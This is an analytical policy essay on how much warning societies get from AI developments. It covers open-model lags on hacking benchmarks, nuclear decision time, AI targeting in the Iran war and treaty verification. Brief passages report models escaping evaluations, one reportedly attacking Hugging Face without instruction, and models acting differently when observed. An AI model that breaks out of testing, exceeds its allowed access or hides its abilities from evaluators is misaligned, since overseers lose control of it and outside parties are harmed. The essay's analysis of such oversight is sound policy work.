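AISI gave open and closed models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated networks. It looked for the closed model that each open model matched and counted the months between their releases. In July, open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Others have found similar lags. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, judged in July that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about level overall with a US model from December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a hacking index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

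AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the first open-weight model to reach Mythos's level. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, it did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June.

| Open model | Closed model it matched | What the evaluators measured | Lag |
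|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Simulated networks (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | Hacking index (Barry) | 6–7 months |
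| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Newer simulated networks (AISI) | About 5 months |

An open model took about five months to match Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the Preview, which seems likely, the buffer that began in April lasted about seven months.

These figures depend on the choice of test. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. A month later, Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a UK–US evaluation in which Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for top US models. Both results could be right, because a model can be good at finding flaws but poor at completing an attack.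 Converting the gap in scores into months would also require knowing how fast scores rise.

Attackers gain from lower prices as well as from access. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, an attacker could try about 45 targets with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the cost of trying one with Opus 4.5.

Even if the lag holds steady, defenders get no rest, because the leading models keep improving. After models began completing The Last Ones, AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. No security staff were watching the network, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects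 open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, so the time defenders have to prepare has already begun.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use software that security testers built for practice attacks. It lets an AI agent search a network and try one weakness after another. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC largely attributes the lower cost of attacks to the wide availability of these tools and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models, which run on a company's own servers. Some attackers can therefore use a closed model before open models catch up, although the closed model's developer can still cut them off.

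The rise in attacks started too early to be explained by the end of the Mythos buffer. It began in September, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. The open models that AISI had tested by July were level with closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The NCSC also says that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. So these attackers mostly used older capabilities against organisations that had not taken long-recommended security measures.

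Some defenders had been using the delay to fix flaws in their software. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The schools and small firms that use such software still have to install the fixes, and a longer delay would not have helped those that were not using the time they had.

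Anyone who waited for attacks to rise before preparing would have started late. On 3 November, officials had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may refer to different counts, but reports of attacks always take time to collect, and a clear trend takes longer to appear.

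### Whether restricting access would help

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that limits on access are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. One discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat them, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. Nuclear controls are somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical requirement, so a government trying to stop its spread would have to control more and more, including open-weight releases and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries.

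Kapoor and Narayanan would put resilience first, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. This includes AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They cite as a precedent the automated bug-finding tools that have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could use these tools, but defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

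The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify "extraordinary" limits on what companies may sell. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in a paper that Toner criticises, proposing to track advanced chips, lock down model weights and build in safeguards, with no end date.

The best argument for restriction is that resilience takes time to build. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stockpiles and sturdier infrastructure take much longer to put in place than software patches. Releasing an open model is also irreversible. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that no lab can enforce a guardrail once people have downloaded the weights. If a hospital needs two years to replace its network and the delay before dangerous capabilities spread is five months, telling it to become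 resilient does not solve the problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restriction can add a few months at most. In this example, three extra months would still leave the hospital 16 months short. Restriction would have to last for years to give the hospital enough time, and nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that one government can manage that. The US ban applied to American companies, but the open models that caught up came from China.

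American restrictions might still slow Chinese developers indirectly. Researchers at Graphistry, one of the two firms that tested GLM-5.2, suggested that Z.ai may have trained it on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a technique called distillation. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment. If Graphistry is right, limiting access to leading models would also delay models trained on their outputs, but the evidence is thin.

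A developer can also restrict its own model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Cutting the data may have made the model less skilled at hacking than it would have been, but it did not prevent a dangerous level of skill from becoming publicly available.

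Heavy-handed restriction could also discourage disclosure. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who expect a sudden ban may hesitate to tell the government about a dangerous capability. Officials would then find out later and have less time before the capability spreads. They recommend starting now to build the capacity to evaluate open models, so that a ban is not the only option in an emergency.

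The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and Toner favours limited delays. A delay of weeks or months is useful when defenders have a specific job to finish, such as patching a browser. When defences take years to build, such a delay barely helps, and defenders have to start work based on a forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan say governments tend not to do this because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

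### Stockpiles, spare capacity and recovery plans

Physical reserves and recovery plans are useful even if forecasts are wrong about the date or the attacker. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and remedying the damage. For attacks on infrastructure, their remedies include redundant equipment, rapid repair plans and compensation schemes. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and planning for economy-wide recovery after a major cyberattack.

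Stockpiles and spare capacity work best together. Suppose a region in an epidemic uses 100,000 masks a day and has 6 million in storage. The stock lasts 60 days with no new supply. If local factories make 40,000 a day, it lasts 100 days, and if they can double their output, it lasts 300. The extra 200 days come from factory capacity that stood idle before the epidemic, and accountants tend to see idle capacity as waste.

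In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, a US policy research organisation, Jackson (2026) argues on competitive grounds for paying for such reserves. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and that people struggle to understand errors, let alone respond, when they have little spare time or capacity. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common because they act quickly inside systems that are already complicated.

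He therefore measures success in the AI race by net benefit over time, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. In an invented example, one country adopts advanced AI immediately, gains 100 units a year and loses 40 to incidents. Another spends two years preparing, then gains 100 a year and loses 15. The second country's total overtakes the first's just under seven years after the first country adopts.

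Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, and the result depends on how long the race lasts. If an early leader could use its advantage to shut out everyone else within two years, the prepared country would never catch up. He argues that the benefits will build up gradually, as they usually do with new technology. A company that expects to go bankrupt next year if it falls behind may still refuse to pay for reserves.

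NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Two years would be enough time to stock spare parts and rehearse manual operation, but probably too little to rebuild much of the national grid.

### When the first holder is the danger

Defenders benefited from the Mythos buffer because Anthropic announced the model and shared it with them. A hostile state could keep an equally capable model secret and use it at once, so its targets might first learn of the capability from the attack itself. Slower spread would only leave those targets without a comparable model for longer.

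A misaligned model could do harm before its developer releases it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A ban on public release would not have prevented these incidents, though they do not show that the models had hostile aims.

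Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover. She writes that societies have often adapted to criminals having dangerous tools, but have no experience with machines more capable than people. Offline backups and manual controls would still help against some attacks by such a system if people had set them up beforehand. The other options are to slow frontier development or to detect the danger inside the organisation that holds the model.

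## Whether earlier warning and faster analysis give leaders more time

When defences are not ready, leaders depend on noticing an attack early and understanding it quickly. Nuclear warning is a demanding test of how much AI can help, because leaders may have only minutes to decide and cannot undo a mistaken launch.

### From launch to order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the US would respond to a large nuclear attack. An intercontinental missile may give only 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and submarine-launched, regional and hypersonic missiles just a few minutes.

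Infrared satellites would probably detect the launch first. Officers then look for confirmation from an independent kind of sensor, such as radar, because something harmless might trigger a false alarm in one type. Meanwhile, they assess the warning data in a series of conferences over secure lines. If the evidence gets stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and review the possible responses. A president who decides to strike proves his identity with codes from a card and picks from a set of prepared options. The Pentagon's command centre turns that choice into a short encrypted message, which the launch crews check before they act.

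The table divides up a 25-minute warning. The total falls within Hays's range, but the times for the individual steps are invented.

| Step | What happens | Invented time (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of the launch | 1 |
| Assessment | Officers seek confirmation and hold the first conference | 7 |
| Briefing | Advisers describe the attack and the options to the president | 4 |
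| Decision | The president chooses | 6 |
| Order | Staff send the message, and crews check it and launch | 7 |

Detection, assessment and the order take 15 minutes, which leaves a decision window of 10 minutes. The briefing takes 4 of those, so the president has 6 minutes to choose. If AI made detection and assessment instant, the president would have 14. That is a big improvement but still very little time to contact the other government, wait for an answer and consult allies. If a submarine's missile would land after 10 minutes, the same improvement would leave a window of 3 minutes, which is shorter than the briefing.

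AI probably can't remove all of that delay, because a ground-based warning radar generally can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, however fast the software is.

These limits apply to launch on warning. Hays describes two alternatives, responding after the first explosions or waiting until the attack is over. The US is deliberately vague about its intentions, and its plans contain elements of all three options. A government willing to wait could have hours to decide if enough of its weapons and communications would survive.

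Many crises also develop slowly. Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have days or weeks in some cases. In Hays's own scenario, months of cyberattacks are followed by the collapse of diplomacy, and Russia disperses its mobile missiles before any launch. If analysts noticed the dispersal five days before a possible attack instead of two, leaders would gain three days. Processing a launch signal faster could never save that much, because the missile's whole flight takes half an hour at most. AI is therefore likely to add more time by spotting preparations than by tracking missiles already in the air. Watching rival AI projects for early signs could add time in the same way, since a sign might come months ahead.

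Early signs are also harder to interpret. A government may disperse its missiles because it plans to attack or because it fears an attack. Hays warns that automated pattern recognition could pick up ambiguous signals and set off premature alerts.

### The claim that AI adds "decision space"

Supporters of military AI often argue that it gives leaders more "decision space", meaning more time and better information for a choice. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that people would keep authority over nuclear decisions. But a command could accelerate decisions without giving people longer to make them.

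Hays describes how AI might give leaders more time. If it made warning data clearer and more certain, more people could join the conferences and talk for longer. AI might shorten assessment by separating real missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, and it might deliver the order faster by rerouting messages around jamming. It might also simulate how an adversary would react to each option. Hays says the gain depends on people designing and operating the system correctly, and he recommends putting resilience ahead of speed. He cites the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, to show what can happen when people have too little time to deliberate.

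In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, the think tank that also published Hays's paper, held a workshop on AI in nuclear command for 30 specialists, including government officials. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) concludes that assumptions about decision time and stability remain "untested against alternative approaches". Participants knew of no agreed US method for comparing an AI system with a change of doctrine, a reorganisation or a simpler technical upgrade. A government could gain time by changing its doctrine, for example by giving up launch on warning, without buying any software.

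The Federation found that a comparison was missing, which doesn't show that AI fails to save time. Its finding also comes from a one-day discussion, and AI has improved enormously since. But even with better models, a government still wouldn't know whether a cheaper or safer change would have given its leaders the same extra minutes. To help find out, organisers could run the same simulated attack with and without AI analysis, and again under a rule against launch on warning, then record how long each leader had to choose. Shanahan thinks such exercises are crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

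Some workshop participants worried that AI would shorten the decision window, because fast analysis encourages fast decisions and raises the tempo of a conflict. Shanahan, the founding director of the US military's AI programme Project Maven, also thinks the risks of much faster nuclear timelines probably outweigh the benefits.

AI can also increase the time leaders need to decide. Leaders who don't know how a system reached its assessment have to ask, and Shanahan points out that a real crisis may leave no time for that. If AI shortens assessment by 4 minutes but its conclusions take 5 minutes to question, the president has one minute less to decide. Skipping the questions would save time but come close to delegating the decision to the system.

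### Why early alarms need checking

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days. It faces one real attack in 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Over that period it gives about 100 false alarms and very probably detects the one attack, so an alarm is real about 1% of the time:

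P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

Operators could get earlier warning by lowering the alarm threshold so that the system responds to weaker signs. If false alarms then rise to 1% of days, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

| Invented warning system | False alarms in 100,000 days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 100 | about 1% |
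| Looser threshold | 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| Original threshold, with AI removing nine in ten false alarms | 10 | about 9% |
| Original threshold, confirmed by an independent sensor | 0.1 | about 91% |
| Looser threshold, confirmed by an independent sensor | 1 | about 50% |

The last two rows assume that the confirming sensor is as accurate as the original system and that their errors are independent. Confirmation makes an alarm far more believable, but it takes time. Suppose the looser threshold gives an alarm 4 minutes earlier, but officers need 7 minutes to check it instead of 2. The confirmed warning then reaches the president a minute later than before. Leaders could keep the extra minutes by skipping the check, but they would be acting on an alarm that is false 999 times in 1,000.

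AI that recognises debris or sunlight could improve these odds without a long wait. That seems a more promising use than reacting to weaker signals, though an alarm with a 9% chance of being real would still need confirmation. AI could undermine that confirmation if the same model interpreted both sensors, because a single software error, or false data planted by a rival, might then produce two matching alarms. Hays raises a related problem with the many newer satellites joining the US warning network. They lack the strict nuclear certification of the older ones, so it is unclear how much weight their data should get.

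The 1% figure applies to an ordinary day. On a crisis day with a 1% chance of attack, an alarm would be real about 91% of the time with the original threshold and 50% with the looser one. Leaders are therefore right to take alarms more seriously in a crisis. But nobody can measure the chance of attack on a given day. If leaders put it at 1% when it is really 0.1%, they will think an alarm from the looser system has a 50% chance of being real when it has only a 9% chance.

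In 1979, a mistake with a training tape caused a false warning at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. According to Hays, officials held a threat assessment conference but did not escalate to a missile attack conference. Any plan to use earlier alarms has to leave officials enough time to assess a warning before escalating.

### Who gets the time that AI saves

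Faster analysis gives people longer to deliberate only if the organisation doesn't use the saved time for something else. Suppose a targeting staff has 100 working hours a day, and each target takes 4 hours to prepare and 1 hour to review, so the staff can handle 20 targets a day. AI then cuts preparation to 15 minutes. The staff could still handle 20 targets and review each for 4 hours and 45 minutes, keep the one-hour review and handle 80, or cut the review to 15 minutes and handle 200.

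In the war on Iran that the US and Israel began on 28 February 2026, American commanders used AI to support an extremely high rate of strikes. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that it combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data, then suggested which unit should attack and how. After a strike, it could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

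*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI let commanders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". This is an argument for raising the tempo, in which the enemy's lack of time is an advantage.

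Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators have so little time to review each target that mistakes are inevitable. He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that US forces had mostly run out of designated targets, but Iran was still fighting in November.

Many people worked in parallel and planners had chosen many of the targets in advance, so the 86-second average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. The size of the attacking forces also partly explains the number of strikes. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need review times per target with and without it. The strike totals don't include those times, but they suggest that commanders used much of the added capacity to attack more targets.

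### The disputed causes of the Minab strike

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to the television station KEYT. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved, but O'Connor wrote in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

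Most accounts agree that the US military was using old information. The school was on land that had once belonged to a military base, and Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record after the site changed. An analyst had noticed changes there years earlier. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

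The accounts disagree about AI's role. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled the target lists. They argue that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Klare reports that officials told the New York Times much the same, but he also describes a preliminary military assessment that the site was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision.

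These accounts are mostly compatible. Software could have recommended a target from an outdated record, and a person could then have approved it.

Minab is weaker evidence that reviewers were short of time. Albergotti reports that people would normally have checked a target like this in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Extra hours would have helped only if the reviewers had compared old and new satellite pictures or seen the analyst's note. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths like these often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies the existing process can make the same errors faster.

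After the strike, the US military tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using AI to check existing targets is better than only slowing the process, because reviewers need current information as well as time.

### An experiment with wrong AI advice

There is some experimental evidence that people are more likely to reject bad AI advice when they have longer to think. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) paid 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The participants practised on 15 students, learning the correct answer after each one, and the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in front of them. In eight of those cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

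Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case, and couldn't move on until the time ran out. They rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. Rastogi and colleagues estimate an increase of about 1 percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8. Over 15 seconds, the increase could be from 1.5 to 27 points.

In the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, whether they had 10 seconds or 25. But the AI was wrong in about a quarter of those cases, so participants must have accepted most of the mistakes it made on its own. Extra time seems to have helped with the planted errors because the researchers chose cases that people knew enough to get right.

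Another experiment tested how to divide a limited amount of time. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. This helped them reject wrong, low-confidence predictions if they could also see the AI's confidence, but overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time.

Presidents and generals decide under different conditions from the participants in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment. A president has expert advisers and far more at stake, but doesn't get 15 practice rounds with the correct answer after each one, as the participants did. A rival may also be trying to deceive the AI system. The experiment makes it plausible that leaders would catch more errors with more time, provided they or their advisers have some independent basis for doubting the AI. It can't show how many minutes they would need, and even with 25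 seconds, participants accepted a third of the planted errors.

### Rules for protecting the saved time

An organisation that wants people to spend saved time deliberating has to stop others from using it to increase output. Asking for human approval is not enough. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that approval may not ensure human control when AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

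One possible rule is a minimum review period. The participants in the experiment had to wait, whereas a busy officer can approve a target as soon as it appears. If every target needed 30 minutes of review, one desk staffed around the clock could handle 48 a day. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 21 desks, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large military could provide. Fixed targets could have a longer minimum because a building will still be there tomorrow. Mobile missile launchers may need a shorter one, and defences against incoming missiles can't wait for a review.

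A minimum review period doesn't limit the total number of targets, because commanders can add reviewers, and it doesn't ensure that anyone looks carefully. A daily cap on targets would keep commanders from using every hour AI saves for more strikes, and they could raise it only after checking the results of earlier attacks. Lewis considers those checks essential, since a military that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Reviewers should also have to look at a recent image of the site and search for earlier warnings about it, which might have mattered more at Minab than another day of review.

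Commanders would probably want exceptions to the rules in an emergency, and a long war can make everything seem like an emergency. Requiring a named officer to record the reason for each exception would at least make overuse visible. The rules also have a military drawback, because a rival that knows about a delay can use it to move or hide.

A 30-minute minimum would rule out launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack that would arrive in 25 minutes. That would be a major change of doctrine, and a government would accept it only if it trusted its forces to survive the attack. But nuclear command already includes some deliberate delay. Hays notes that the designers of the electronic locks on most US nuclear weapons built in friction to leave room for final human oversight.

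A more modest rule would give the president any minutes that AI saves. If assessment in the invented timeline fell from 7 minutes to 3, planners would keep the same deadline for the order, and the president would have 10 minutes to choose instead of 6.

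## Monitoring rival AI systems and projects

Early signs of danger can come from a rival's AI as well as from its missiles. A government might watch a rival's AI development, its deployed systems, or AI agents that nobody controls. Each leaves different traces, and different people can notice them.

### What outsiders can see

Development is the easiest to see. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that a leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot for a state to put underground easily. Governments can watch these sites with satellites and spies, and chip makers and power companies know who is placing large orders. The signs may appear a year or more before a model is finished. AI can help by comparing satellite pictures, shipping records and power use across more sites than analysts could check by hand.

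Anyone who can buy access to a rival's deployed system can test it, and AI can run thousands of tests cheaply. If the developer publishes the weights, as many Chinese companies do, outsiders can study the model directly. They may see a secret military system only when it is used in an exercise or an attack. In each case the system already exists, so detecting it usually gives people time to prepare for its wider use but not for its arrival.

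Tests can also underrate a model. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), explains that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly but solve it when it has enough computing power to reason for longer. A tester with a small budget could therefore miss an ability that a state would pay to use. A capable system may also behave differently when it can tell it is being observed, so good behaviour in a test is only weak reassurance.

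An uncontrolled agent can operate without any new construction. The first sign might be an unexplained bill for computing power or a login with a stolen password, and the developer or a cloud company would probably see it before any government did. They could see it only minutes before serious harm, or afterwards. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes an internal OpenAI model that, without instruction, broke out of testing and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI monitors can search activity logs for such behaviour, but people already review only a tiny share of what these monitors flag.

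The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control borrows a method from intelligence work, in which analysts list the signs to watch for and attach warning levels to them so that policymakers know when to intervene. Agreeing on the levels beforehand could shorten deliberation, since officials wouldn't have to argue during an incident about whether it was serious.

### When a sign adds time

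Monitoring adds time only if the sign comes before the danger and someone has a response ready. In a hypothetical example, satellites show a rival clearing ground for a huge data centre. Construction will take 10 months and training 4, so L, the time from the first sign to the danger, is 14 months. The watching government needs 1 month to notice the site, 3 to work out what it is for and 2 to carry out a response such as an inspection. That leaves a decision window of 8 months. If AI cut the analysis to 1 month, the window would be 10 months.

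Now suppose the government has no inspectors and no agreed way to request a visit, and needs another 12 months to arrange both. Execution then takes 14 months, and the window is minus 4 months, even though the satellites detected the site just as early as before. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends that governments start as soon as possible on reporting rules, secure ways for companies to disclose information, and protection for whistleblowers.

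A software advance may leave no visible trace. If engineers find a much better training method, they can use it in an existing data centre with the same chips and electricity bill. Outsiders may learn of it only when the finished model appears.

Something like this happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that R1 needed far less money and infrastructure than leading US models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from two US administrations said they were surprised. The surprise did little lasting damage because R1 was not a weapon, but a more dangerous model could arrive the same way.

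Changes in how people use models can also make estimates based on hardware less reliable. A November 2026 post from Forethought attributes a recent speed-up in AI progress largely to letting models use more computing power while they work on a problem. Satellite images can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a new model or running an existing one with more computing power.

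### Inspections that reveal only what they must

Watching from outside is unreliable, so two rivals might both prefer inspections if these didn't expose their secrets. Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, proposes protecting those secrets through structured transparency, which controls exactly what information passes from one side to the other. He thinks it could let states prove they are keeping to an arms control agreement, and so fear each other less. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the idea into five components, and *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) compares them to the parts of a secure letter.

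Suppose two states have agreed to limit the computing used in any training run, and an inspector needs to know whether one data centre has complied.

| Component | What it would do in the inspection | Part of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | A program reads the chips' records, which the inspector never sees | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The program answers only yes or no, so the inspector can't work out the rest | Leaving sensitive details out |
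| Input verification | Digital signatures show that the records came from the chips | The signature |
| Output verification | A further check shows that the agreed program produced the answer | The wax seal |
| Flow governance | Neither state can change the question or the recipient on its own | A safe with a combination lock |

Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot of information if the inspector may keep asking questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can identify one possibility among about a million. Drexler's tools include limits on how often someone may ask and filters on what they may ask. They also include AI that searches protected data for signs of a specific threat, such as bioterrorism or a rogue AI, without giving a person the data.

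In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centres. An AI inspector could read secret code and report only whether the project had kept to the rules. Its hosts could then erase it, whereas they can't erase a human visitor's memory. But neither state would trust an inspector that the other had trained, so they would first have to build and check one together. Drexler acknowledges that structured transparency still has problems with reliability, trust and the amount of computing it needs.

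A more basic gap is that a signed record can show what a known chip did but provides no information about chips the inspector doesn't know exist.

### Verification in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has drafted a treaty that tries to close this gap by finding the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe. A coalition led by the US and China would enforce the ban, though Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

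The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The chip limit would make it hard for a small hidden group to break the ban, but a government that expelled the inspectors from a large site could break it almost at once. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need roughly four years to reach the illegal threshold. A data centre with 10,000 would need a little over two days.

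Crossing the threshold would not itself be a catastrophe, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations as the threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips intact gives other countries little time to react if one defects. If the coalition dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because it would also end most present uses of AI.

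Coalition members would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power-use data, intelligence work, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. At monitored sites, inspectors would first check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

Better algorithms would erode all of this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. To keep the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about 5 chips after one year and 2 after two, and after three years even one chip would be too many. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at once. The coalition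 would have plenty of warning of steady progress but might have none before a jump.

The treaty therefore also bans some research, which is much harder to see than a data centre. Scher and colleagues think it is possible to check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview them and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would look for unapproved methods in the training runs that the treaty allows. An unfamiliar method would be a sign of secret research. The research ban seems the weakest part of the scheme, because a handful of researchers in a secret state project could avoid every interview and might need few chips to test an idea.

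The technical parts are at very different stages:

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and supply-chain records | In use |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Feasible now if the owner lets inspectors in |
| Software for analysing data that the analyst can't see | Available in Syft, a software platform, since at least 2021 |
| Security features on AI chips | Present on the H100, though Nvidia didn't design them to verify treaties |
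| Chips that report their location | Proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025 |
| Remote proof of what a chip is computing | In its early stages, according to Scher and colleagues |
| Tamper-resistant monitors inside chips | The treaty's members would have to develop them |
| AI inspectors that both sides trust | Proposed |

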